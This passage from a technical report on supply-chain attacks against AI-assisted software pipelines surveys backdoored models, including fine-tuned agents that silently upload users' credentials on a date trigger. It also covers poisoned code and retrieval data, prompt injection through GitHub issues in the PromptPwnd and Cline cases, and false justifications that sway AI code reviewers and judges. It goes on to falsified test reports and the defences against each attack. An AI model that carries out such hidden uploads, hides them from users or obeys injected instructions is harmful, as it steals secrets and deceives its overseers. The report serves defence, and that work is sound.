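These rates are the share of prompts for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. That is a reasonable measure for an attacker who gets many chances, but it overstates the danger of a single run. The poisoned models almost never produced the command on prompts without the trigger. They also scored about as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks, so a team that chose its model by those scores would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

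The attack's success depended heavily on the style of the poisoned documents. Sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command had little effect, with a success rate of 3.2% for the largest model and the file-path trigger. The 92.7% success rate came from documents such as changelogs and manuals that described the command as the normal procedure. Hu and colleagues think the models learned this as a fact about the world, which later training on clean conversations did not correct. Such documents are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical writing.

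The experiment does not show that 250 documents can take over an agent. A share of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single test on the largest model. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour they want. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since success rose with size throughout their tests. However, commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters and go through training stages that the experiment did not include.

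### Getting the documents into the training data

The attacker also has to get the poison past the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a large public web archive. When they inserted their own comments into archived copies, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed an open set of filters. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of about 0.13% of pages in the archive.

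By this estimate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data, which is feasible for a program that posts comments automatically. Getting 500,000 in would take almost 400 million pages. However, the inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so they are not equivalent to the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues, which each contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish. Graf and colleagues also posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection would stop some comments, and the results would differ for developers who filter their training data differently.

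Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a test, rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the comments that promoted an opinion.

Planted opinions faded with later training. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose of these comments raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After ordinary instruction training, the preference was 54.0%, less than three points above a clean model. Smaller models kept more of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for commands. Neither study tested why, but one possible explanation is that a backdoor lies dormant during training on clean data because its trigger never appears, whereas a general preference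 has no such protection.

### Fine-tuned agents with a hidden tool call

Fine-tuning gives an attacker more control, especially one who publishes the finished model. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes an agent that performs well until a certain date. The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations of an agent carrying out programming tasks and made two copies of each, one of them poisoned. The poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials.

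The researchers fine-tuned two open models on both sets. When the date was in 2026, the agents uploaded the credentials in at least 99.6% of cases, nearly always alongside the call that the user wanted. Their replies almost never mentioned the upload. The original model, when shown the same upload in its context, mentioned it more than 90% of the time, so the silence came from the fine-tuning. The researchers did not have to train the models separately to stay silent, because they had inserted the upload into the poisoned conversations without changing the original replies.

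Pallakonda and colleagues then varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples over 161 training runs. The count mattered again, but the threshold was higher than 250. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, but backdoors commonly worked from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models began uploading credentials even without the trigger, which makes them easier to detect.

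Near the threshold, the attack's success depended partly on chance. Four runs with identical data but different random seeds had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training loss (the measure of error that developers watch during training) was almost the same, so a developer could not have detected the attack from it.

### Models that write insecure code

A poisoned model in a toolchain can do harm without running any command, by writing code with a security flaw. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Flask, a Python framework for building websites. A clean model suggests Flask's own function for filling in a page, which neutralises any scripts that visitors type into a form. The poisoned model suggests another function that looks just as reasonable but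 lacks this protection. The page works normally, so a shop's checkout tests would pass.

The attacker gets this result by planting examples of the insecure code in the fine-tuning data, perhaps in public repositories they have made to look popular. The model may then suggest the insecure code whenever somebody writes that kind of page, or only when a trigger is also present.

A trigger can be a code formatting style instead of a strange word, as Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) showed in *Poison with Style*. Many teams format all their code automatically, and 68% of the 100 most popular Python repositories enforce a style on proposed changes. The researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code when the surrounding code followed one such style. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this worked in up to 95% of cases for one class of flaw, the failure to check input properly. The model's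 scores on two standard coding benchmarks fell by less than 6%. If a team formatted all its code in the chosen style, every request to this model would contain the trigger.

### How the scanner looks for poisoned code models

CodeScan, a scanner by Yan and colleagues, needs only to send prompts to a model and read the answers, so a customer can use it without access to the weights or training data. It relies on a weakness of these attacks. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of the insecure code, it tends to write the rest, even without the trigger.

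The person running the scan names a type of flaw and supplies 20 unfinished pieces of harmless code in which it could occur. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of each piece, has the model continue the code, and repeats this with other tokens from a large vocabulary. The 20 continuations differ for most tokens, but many will have the same structure if the token begins the attacker's code.

Comparing the text directly would miss this, because the model may choose different variable names or file names each time. CodeScan therefore parses each line into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and replaces names and values with placeholders. It then groups the continuations by structure and looks for a dominant group. One rule requires the largest group to have more than five members and to be at least twice the size of the next. When no group meets it, CodeScan calculates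 the entropy of the group sizes:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of continuations in group i. Entropy is highest when all the groups are equally large, and CodeScan drops a set of continuations if H exceeds 85% of that maximum. Harmless code, such as a list of the months, can also be repetitive, so a second language model checks whether the shared structure contains the flaw.

The researchers tested 117 models. Of the 111 with about 7 billion parameters, 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the right insecure code in 81 of them. It also flagged two clean models, a false alarm rate of 7.4%. An older scanner, designed for models that write ordinary language, raised false alarms on 70% of the clean models. Attackers could not easily evade CodeScan by using less poisoned data, because it found the insecure code even when there was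 too little poisoned data for the attack to work reliably.

These are strong results, but the scanner finds only the types of flaw it is set to look for. It also missed one of three targets when the researchers trained a single model to produce the same flaw in three different forms. A false alarm rate of 7.4% would also be a problem at scale. If one in a thousand models on a hosting site were poisoned, the scanner would raise about 74 false alarms for each poisoned model.

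### Documents retrieved at run time

Poisoning a document collection requires no model training. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the early attack PoisonedRAG, which planted passages designed to appear in the search results for a particular question and steer the model towards the attacker's answer. Later attacks have kept this two-part structure. The chance of success is the chance that the search returns the document multiplied by the chance that the model then gives the attacker's answer. If these were 80% and 50%, for example, the attack would work 40% of the time.

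*ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one planted document per target question. Its retrieval metric counts any planted document as a hit, even one written for a different question, so it may overstate how often the right document reached the model.

*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) applies the idea to programming assistants that look up examples before they write code. The experiment used a collection of 12,053 pieces of code in which programmers had fixed known flaws. The researchers took 85 such pieces, put flaws back in, and added them to the collection, making up 0.7% of the total. For comparison, they also ran the test with 85 secure versions instead. Even a small share of poisoned code can matter, because a search returns only a few documents, and one that ranks highly for the right query can make up much of the model's input.

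Suppose the shop's agent looks up old bug reports when a test fails. An attacker could file a report attributing failures in the discount tests to a fault in the payment company's test server. The report would contain a false statement but no instructions, and the agent might rely on it for months. Deleting the report would end the attack, which makes it much easier to fix than a poisoned model. However, an agent that keeps a memory of its earlier work may have stored the false conclusion there.

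### Dataset files that run code

Some dataset files can run code when a program opens them, unlike formats such as CSV and JSON, which hold only data. One example is pickle, a format programmers often use to save Python objects. To rebuild the objects, Python calls functions named in the file, so a malicious file can run commands as soon as a program loads it. Python's documentation warns never to load a pickle file from an untrusted source.

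A dataset may also come with a loader, a script that downloads the records and converts them into a usable form. Hugging Face's datasets library ran such scripts for datasets on its site until 2025, when version 4.0 dropped support for them.

In either case, the attacker's code runs just as it would from a malicious package. Checking the records for errors would not help, because the records may be correct and the code runs before anyone can read them. A team that reviews every new package may still overlook this danger because it regards datasets as harmless.

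### Sabotage or ordinary error

Bad test data is common even without an attacker. Santana, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Software Testing with Large Language Models*, interviewed 15 software testers who used language models at work. Nine said the models had produced wrong, incomplete or inconsistent test cases, test data or explanations of defects. They described ordinary mistakes. The study can't show how often these happen today, because it was small and covered models from 2024 and early 2025. But testers who are used to such mistakes will probably correct a poisoned record without asking where it came from.

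Statistics can show that something has changed. If 1% of the shop's generated orders normally use two codes, a night with none among 300 orders is unremarkable, because it should happen about once in 20 nights. Five such nights in a row, with fresh orders each time, would happen by chance less than once in a million, so the staff could be confident that the library no longer behaved as before.

The absence of two-code orders from a dataset doesn't show why someone removed them. A maintainer might have done so because most shops don't allow them, and the resulting data would look the same as if the removal were sabotage. Unlike a falsified test report, a report based on skewed data accurately describes what happened during the tests. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as who made the change, whether the release notes mention it, and whether the bug it hides appeared at about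 the same time.

The shop would restore the missing orders in any case. But if the change was deliberate, whoever made it has also been running code on the machine that holds the publishing key, and the staff would have to replace that key.

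## Falsified test reports and logs

A test report can be false even if the data is sound and the tests work. In the shop's pipeline, a program called the test runner starts each test and records in a results file whether the test passed, failed or was skipped, along with any error message. The reporting script turns this file into the summary that the release gate uses, so the model never sees the tests themselves.

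An attacker who controls the reporting script can make it misreport the results, or make it steal the pipeline's secrets while leaving the report correct. Someone without control of any script may still be able to add a sentence to a log, bug report or code comment that the model will read.

### Turning 96% into 98.5%

Suppose the shop follows a fixed rule and ships only if at least 98% of its tests pass. One night it runs 1,000 tests and 40 fail. The pass rate is 96%, so the rule blocks the release.

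A malicious reporting script relabels 25 of the failures as skipped and leaves skipped tests out of the total. The pass rate becomes 960/975, or 98.5%, and the software ships. The summary still lists 15 failures, so it doesn't look suspiciously clean. The attacker chooses which 25 failures to hide, presumably including every test that caught the checkout charging customers twice.

The attacker didn't need as many as 25. If N tests ran, P passed and the gate requires a share g, the number of failures to drop is the smallest whole number h for which

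P / (N − h) ≥ g, or h ≥ N − P/g

Here, an attacker would need to skip 21 failing tests (1,000 − 960/0.98 = 20.4, rounded up) or relabel 20 failures as passes. Skipping is nearly as efficient and easier to explain if somebody notices, since real teams often skip tests.

Counting skipped tests in the total would defeat this version of the attack, because the pass rate would still be 960/1,000, or 96%. It would not stop a script that relabels failures as passes. The rule also tolerates 20 failures, so a bug that breaks only ten tests gets through even when the report is accurate.

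### The Codecov Bash Uploader

In the best-known attack on a reporting script, attackers used Codecov's Bash Uploader to steal secrets in 2021. Codecov sells a service that tracks code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute. At the time, many customers' pipelines sent their coverage reports to the company with the Bash Uploader, which they could download and run in a single step.

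Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that the attacker found a key to the company's Google cloud storage in one of its public Docker images. The key was in one of the image's intermediate layers, which anyone with the image could extract. It let the attacker replace the script where customers downloaded it.

According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the attacker first altered the script on 31 January 2021, and customers received the altered version during 108 separate periods before 1 April. The attacker changed only one line, which sent the address of the customer's code repository and all of the job's environment variables to a server outside Codecov. Pipelines often keep passwords and keys in these variables. Codecov's components for GitHub, CircleCI and Bitrise pipelines used the same script, so their users were exposed too.

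On 1 April, a customer found that the checksum of the downloaded script, a short value that changes if the file does, did not match the one Codecov published on GitHub, and emailed the company. The check worked because the stolen key gave access to the storage but not to the GitHub page. Codecov conceded that it had not documented the check properly, which may help explain why nobody reported a mismatch for two months.

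Codecov removed the malicious line, revoked the key and announced the breach on 15 April. Two weeks later it began telling affected customers which variables the attackers had probably taken, and said it had evidence of how some had been used. Security Magazine reported that the attackers reached some of the source code of one victim, the security company Rapid7. Codecov later replaced the script with a signed program and set up alerts for any change to the old one.

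The coverage reports were presumably correct throughout, since the extra line did not alter them. But the script handled those reports on the customer's machine and could just as easily have changed the figures. Customers would have been less likely to notice altered figures than the use of stolen passwords.

### Instructions in issues

Many public projects receive more bug reports, or issues, than their maintainers can read, and by late 2025 some had set up AI jobs in their pipelines to sort them. In December 2025, Aikido Security described a flaw, which it named PromptPwnd, in such jobs. The vulnerable jobs put the text of issues, proposed changes or commit messages into a prompt and gave the model tools and access keys to act on it, so an outsider could influence them just by writing to the project.

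*PromptPwnd* (Daelman) demonstrates the flaw on the job that sorted issues for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The job's agent could run only four commands, for printing text and for viewing, commenting on and editing issues, but these were enough to leak its access keys. Using a private copy of the project with test keys, Aikido's researchers submitted an issue containing an instruction, and the agent edited the issue to include the keys. On the live project, any visitor could have read them. Google fixed the job within four days.

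Aikido found the same pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies. The GitHub Actions for Claude Code and Codex normally run only for users with write access to the repository, but each has a setting that lets anyone trigger it. Daelman reports that with this setting on, an attacker could almost always extract a privileged GitHub token through the Claude action. Keeping the issue's text out of the prompt didn't help, because the agent could look up the issue itself.

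Later work suggests that such mistakes are common. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that thousands of public workflows run AI components and that misconfiguration is widespread, including in projects with a combined total of more than 200,000 GitHub stars. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that runs prompt injections against real GitHub pipelines in temporary repositories, so teams don't have to rely on simulated tool calls.

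### The Cline release

Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, added a job of this kind on 21 December 2025. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude, which had permission to run shell commands, would analyse it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the job could read the code and write on issues but could not change the code or publish anything.

An attacker who controlled the sorting job could still reach the publishing keys indirectly. GitHub lets a project's jobs share a cache, which stores downloaded packages so that each job doesn't have to fetch them again. The attacker could overfill the cache, which makes GitHub delete older entries, and then store altered packages in their place. The nightly release job would load those packages while it held the keys.

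In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding the flaw and reporting it on 1 January. He followed up several times, got no reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the job within half an hour and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one kept working. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which remained available for about eight hours.

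The release did little damage. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that the user had not asked for.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used an AI agent and a public archive of GitHub activity to reconstruct an earlier stage of the attack. On 28 January, an account named to resemble one of GitHub's own opened an issue with an instruction in its title for Claude to install a package. The wording came from tests Khan had run in a public repository. This was 12 days before Khan published and about four weeks after Cline received his report. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point, because the package was harmless and there was similar activity against another company.

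Khan had also noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that a poisoned cache would cause. This evidence is consistent, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen, so the issue title is only the likely way in.

Cline concluded that giving a model shell access while it reads outsiders' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Limiting such jobs to the access they need would have helped, but in the Gemini case even an agent that could only edit issues could leak a key.

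The shop's model is in a similar position, since it reads error messages and can run repair commands. Fewer people can write to its logs than to a public issue tracker, but the jqwik case showed that any testing library can print a line in those logs, and the bug tracker passes on text from customers.

### Persuading an AI reviewer

Most measurements of manipulated gates concern code review, in which a model reads a proposed change and approves or rejects it. The attacker wants the model to approve a change that contains a security flaw.

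Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, proposed changes that reintroduced 33 flaws real projects had already fixed. The projects' own review tools, Claude Code or CodeRabbit, rejected 29 of the 33 when the changes had bland descriptions. Stock phrases claiming that the author was an expert or the code was secure made no lasting difference and sometimes aroused suspicion.

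The researchers then had a language model write a tailored justification and, after each rejection, rewrite it to answer the reviewer's objections. This succeeded for 32 of the 33 flaws, including 28 of the 29 that the reviewers had first rejected. One justification contained a mathematical "proof" that the flaw was impossible, and the reviewer gave the change 10 out of 10 for security. Each attempt cost less than two dollars. An attacker can refine the justification on a private copy of the project and submit only the version that worked to the real reviewer.

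When the researchers removed the description and, where necessary, the commit message and code comments, the reviewers rejected every change except the four they had accepted to begin with.

Review agents seem to be persuaded by justifications they can't check. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on about 1,000 harmful changes, using 15 kinds of description. Even a weak model often noticed when a description mentioned tests that the change did not include. Claims that the team had already approved the change were much harder to resist, and some weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the changes that came with this claim. GLM-5, a mid-ranked agent, approved some changes with this claim but rejected over 80% of those same changes under other descriptions. The best agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rejected most changes whatever the description.

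One such claim would be a false note in the shop's logs that the team had accepted the discount failures last week. The model could not check the note from the test summary.

In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) added false comments to flawed code and refined them against four AI vulnerability detectors. At least one comment changed the verdict for more than 90% of the flaws that each detector had caught. Comments styled as passing test logs were the least effective of the ten kinds, but still worked 46.4% of the time. One detector's output included the objection that passing tests might not cover every situation. Invented reports from code-analysis tools worked at least 70% of the time, and a plain one-line note worked 68.7% of the time.

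Telling the detectors not to trust comments barely helped three of the four. A separate model that deleted any comment it couldn't verify from the code cut the attack's success rate to below 3%. The rate would probably be higher if the attacker could refine the comments against the filter, which Wu and Nita-Rotaru did not allow.

### Newer reviewers, and an attack on the code itself

Current models are harder to persuade. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated several of these attacks on 159 known flaws, with reviewers based on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They counted an attack as successful only if the reviewer approved the change and a working exploit confirmed that the flaw was still there.

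| Study | Reviewer | What the attacker refines | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Claude Code and CodeRabbit | Description and comments | 97% |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Four detectors on small or older models | Code comments | 91–100% |
| Gong and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Description | 8.2% |
| | | Code comments | 1.3% |
| | | The code | 20.8% |
| | | Code, description and replies to the reviewer | 44.0% |
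| Gong and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Description | 1.3% |
| | | Code comments | 1.3% |
| | | The code | 15.7% |

Better models may not account for all of the fall from 97% to 8.2% for refined descriptions. Gong and colleagues let their reviewers run code, while the earlier experiment did not let Claude Code do so. They also gave the attacker five attempts instead of eleven, but that probably mattered less, since 13 of the 17 attacks on Claude Code had succeeded within three.

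Their own attack uses the reviewer's feedback as a guide. In one case, a package that serves files to a website had a faulty check, and the reviewer complained that it let visitors read neighbouring folders. The attacker really did fix that check, and the reviewer tested the fix, found that it worked and approved the change. But the attacker had left the package able to follow symbolic links, a kind of shortcut, to files outside the permitted folder.

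Adding both a persuasive description and replies to the code raised the success rate against Sonnet 5 to 44.0%, although adding either one alone made no statistically significant difference. The researchers did not try the combination on GPT-5.5.

They then tried extra checks on the 33 attacks that had beaten Sonnet 5. A newer model, Fable 5.1, caught 18. Sonnet 5 caught 23 when told to check whether the change removed the underlying cause, at about four times the cost of an ordinary review. It caught 29 when given a working exploit to run before it approved anything. None of these checks led the reviewers to reject the genuine fixes for the same flaws. A real reviewer rarely has an exploit for a flaw nobody has reported, so 29 is closer to an upper limit on what reviewers would catch in practice.

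### Models that grade text

A release gate resembles what researchers call a judge, a model that scores or compares text. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an automated search for effective injections that succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. It also cites a test of 12 models in which the choice of prompt template alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The wording of the shop's own prompt could therefore affect the gate's robustness a good deal, even if nobody has tampered with the prompt.

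An attacker may not need access to the model that makes the decision. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks carried over from one open model to another at rates of 50.5 to 62.6%. Neither work tested a release gate, and the code-review results suggest the strongest current models would do better.

### A fixed rule or a model's judgement

A fixed rule that uses only the numbers in a test report can't be influenced by the report's text, but it also can't distinguish a broken checkout page from a misspelt button. A model is useful because it can consider which tests failed, but to do that it has to read text that an attacker may have written.

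The next table compares the two on the shop's 1,000 tests. In all but one row, 40 tests should fail. The last column shows the result of applying the same 98% rule to a separate count of the test runner's original results file.

| Manipulation | 98% rule using the script's summary | Model reading the summary | 98% rule using a separate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script drops 25 failures | Ships | May ship | Blocks |
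| An error message calls the failures harmless | Blocks | May ship | Blocks |
| A log line instructs the model to approve | Blocks | May ship | Blocks |
| None, but ten checkout tests fail | Ships | May hold it back | Ships |
| A package changes failures to passes in the results file | Ships | Probably ships | Ships |
| Skewed test data never triggers the bug, so nothing fails | Ships | Probably ships | Ships |

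In the first row, the model is unlikely to detect that the night's total is 25 tests short. It would need the usual total for comparison, and the script could hide the shortfall by printing 1,000.

### Counting again from the raw results

The separate count works because the reporting script has no part in it. A second job on another machine reads the results file and computes the total itself. It should also have its own list of expected tests and treat any that are missing or unexpectedly skipped as failures. If its total differs from the script's, staff have evidence of a fault or an attack, much as Codecov's customer did when two checksums disagreed.

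This takes little effort, but the shop then has to trust the results file instead of the script, and the test-data library could still alter that file. To detect such a change, the shop would have to rerun at least some of the tests on a clean machine, without the library or with an older version of it.

The shop could also combine the two kinds of gate. A release would have to pass the separate count, and the model could then block a release that passed but not approve one that failed. A sentence in a log could no longer get a release with 40 failures approved, though it might still keep the model from blocking one with ten failed checkout tests. A rule that any failed checkout test blocks the release would prevent this, but if those tests failed overnight for a harmless reason, the release would have to wait until someone was available.

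## Verifying components before they are used

The shop's staff can check most of the pipeline's inputs before they run or reach the model. They can confirm that a component is the one they approved, find out who built it, and search its contents for signs of an attack. Confirming its identity and origin isn't enough, because a malicious component can match the approved file exactly and come from the expected builder.

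### Hashes, signatures and build records

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash when using a modern function such as SHA-256.

The staff pin the test-data library by recording the approved version's hash in a file in the shop's repository. Every night the installer downloads the library, computes its hash and stops if it differs from the recorded one. A match shows that the machine has received the approved file, but not that the file was safe when the staff approved it. Pinning only a version label is weaker, because someone who controls the source may be able to move the label to different code, as the Trivy attackers did.

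A signature connects a file to a publisher. The publisher uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. Anyone checking the signature has to get the public key from a place the attacker doesn't control, or the attacker can supply a false key along with the false file.

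A file's provenance is a record of how it was built. The build service writes and signs this record, which identifies the source code repository and version, the build instructions, and the resulting file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard for such records.

| Check | What the shop compares | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | The file's hash with the one on record | This is the file the staff approved | Whether the approved file was safe |
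| Signature | The signature with the publisher's public key | Someone with the private key signed this file | Who has the key now, and what the file does |
| Provenance | The recorded source and build process with the expected ones | Where the file came from and how | Whether the source or the build process was malicious |

### Pinning more than packages

The same methods work for the pipeline's other inputs, though not equally well.

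| Component | What the shop can pin | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | The version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies | A package downloads more code while it runs |
| Prompt template | The hash of the template | The program puts harmful text into a blank |
| Dataset | The hash of the file | The approved data already had a gap |
| Open model | The hash of every file, including the chat template | The weights contain a backdoor from training |
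| Model reached through a provider | A dated version name, if the provider offers one | The provider changes something behind the name |
| Tool description | The hash of the name, description and input specification | The tool's code or its replies change |

The recorded hashes need to be stored where an attacker who can edit the component cannot change them. Codecov's customer could spot the altered script because Codecov kept the checksum elsewhere. If the shop stored its template's hash in the same prompt library as the template, an attacker with the library's password could replace both.

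Generated test data has no fixed file to pin, but the staff could have the library generate a small sample from the same random seed every night and compare its hash with the previous night's. The hash should change only when the library or its settings do. The actual tests could still use fresh orders.

Shaikh and Montaruli recommend hashing each tool's description and input specification when an agent first connects, and warning the user or rejecting the tool if the hash later changes. None of the frameworks they examined does this. The hashes have to be saved between sessions, or the shop's agent would accept a new description each night as if it were the first. The check would catch a changed description but would miss a change like the one in postmark-mcp, which affected only the code.

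An inventory of components, often called a software bill of materials, lists everything a program contains, with versions and preferably hashes. It helps staff find out quickly after an attack whether they ran the malicious version and on which nights, but it doesn't make any component safer. It is especially useful for packages that nobody chose, such as the copy of LiteLLM that McMahon's MCP plugin pulled in. For an AI-assisted toolchain, the inventory should also cover models, prompt templates, skills and tool descriptions. Otherwise the shop could find out which library it used on a given night but not which instructions its model received.

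### Genuine records for malicious releases

On 1 June 2026, attackers published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with the Miasma worm inside. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the packages had valid SLSA provenance and passed every other check on their origin.

They went out through trusted publishing, which npm introduced so that projects wouldn't need permanent publishing tokens. As Datadog Security Labs describes it, the maintainer registers a repository and workflow (the file of instructions for a pipeline job) as the package's trusted publisher. When the workflow runs, it sends npm proof of its identity. If the proof matches the registered details, npm issues a short-lived credential that can do little besides publish the package.

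The Red Hat attackers took over a maintainer's account and used it to add a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches, which are separate lines of development within a repository. This avoided the protections on the main branch. Proulx (2026), who wrote the BoostSecurity analysis, explains that npm accepted the releases because it checked the workflow's filename but not its branch. The provenance records accurately named the temporary branches, so customers could have spotted the attack by comparing those branches with the one Red Hat normally used, but not by checking only that the records were valid.

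According to Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*, many projects don't fill in an npm settings field that would have stopped releases from snapshot branches. Doing so takes about five minutes per package.

A stricter branch rule would not have stopped the May attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance standard, describes the attack in three steps. An outsider proposed a change, and a badly configured job ran the code in it with the trusted repository's permissions. That code put altered packages in a cache that TanStack's release job later used. When the release job loaded them, the attacker's code searched the machine's memory for the job's identity token and used it to publish directly to npm. The token came from the real release job, so the details npm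 received were correct.

LiteLLM's malicious October release was another case in which the project's own pipeline signed the attacker's code. Signatures and provenance still stop outsiders who have only a stolen publishing token, but they can't show that the code is safe.

### Abandoned repository names

Trusted publishing also had a flaw that let attackers publish without breaking into a project. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that npm identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. If a project gave up its repository's name on GitHub, somebody else could claim the name, run a workflow there and publish under the project's package name. A matching name therefore did not prove that the workflow belonged to the project, as maintainers had thought it did.

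Bloom Security, which discovered the flaw and named it SlugFest, found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million combined downloads. An attacker could have taken over these packages, but they were not known to contain malware. Bloom also reports blocking a customer's AI agent from installing one of them. This shows that agents try to install such packages, but not that the customer was under attack.

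GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem. *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (Smith, 2026) explains that a trusted-publisher setting now expires unless the project successfully publishes with it within 48 hours of creating it. Old settings that nobody ever used can no longer authorise a release by whoever takes over the name.

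A pinned hash would have protected existing users of the vulnerable packages, because an attacker who took over a package's name could add a new version but could not make a different file match the pinned hash.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning has also failed when programs recorded a hash but didn't check it. Coding agents install plugins from online marketplaces. A plugin can bundle skills, commands and MCP servers, and a marketplace can pin it to a Git commit, a snapshot of its code that Git identifies by a 40-character hash. The security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never confirmed that they had received it.

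Some Git hosting services allow a branch name that looks like a commit hash. If the same name could refer to a branch or a commit, Git can choose the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use this to make the agent install different code while reporting that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different form of the same problem.

The remedy in *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) is for the agent to check which commit it has actually installed and stop if it isn't the pinned one.

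AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything once the plugin is installed. However, the attacker must control the plugin's repository, such as by stealing the maintainer's account. GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, so the main form of the attack also needs a plugin hosted elsewhere. These conditions make the flaw less alarming than AIR's headline about millions of affected agents, but they are plausible. In earlier research, AIR found 925 skills that could be hijacked through their repositories, with 134,000 agents affected. AIR sells its own marketplace and says its customers were safe.

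| Agent | Response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' release notes. Codex's notes mention the new check, but the notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes without mentioning this one. A team that relies on release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install that version quickly.

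Many plugins are not pinned to a specific version. Red Hat (2026) warns that updates to Claude Code plugins can arrive without a fixed version or a hash, so a user who reruns the installation gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. Even where components are pinned, attackers can get through. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that attackers used gaps in pinning to disguise malicious commits in GitHub Actions, and that new lock files for workflows do not resolve the question of provenance.

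### Waiting a week

The shop could also refuse to install any version until it has been public for seven days. Some package managers, including pnpm and uv, can apply this rule automatically. Automation matters because agents install more packages than people can review. According to Adebayo, Bloom found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's.

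A seven-day wait would have avoided most of the malicious package releases described so far.

| Malicious component | Time until discovery or removal | Avoided by a seven-day wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0, February 2026 | About 8 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | About 2.5 hours | Yes |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| Karli's two Python packages, July 2026 | Under 2 hours each | Yes |
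| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Yes |
| Karli's poisoned Paperclip skills, July 2026 | About 3 weeks | No |
| Codecov's altered script, 2021 | About 2 months | No |

The table probably overstates how well the rule works, since it can't include attacks that nobody has discovered yet. The two failures involve a skill registry and a script that customers downloaded again for each run, not packages on PyPI or npm. A waiting period is also hard to apply to a remote tool's description, because the operator can change the description at any time without publishing a new version.

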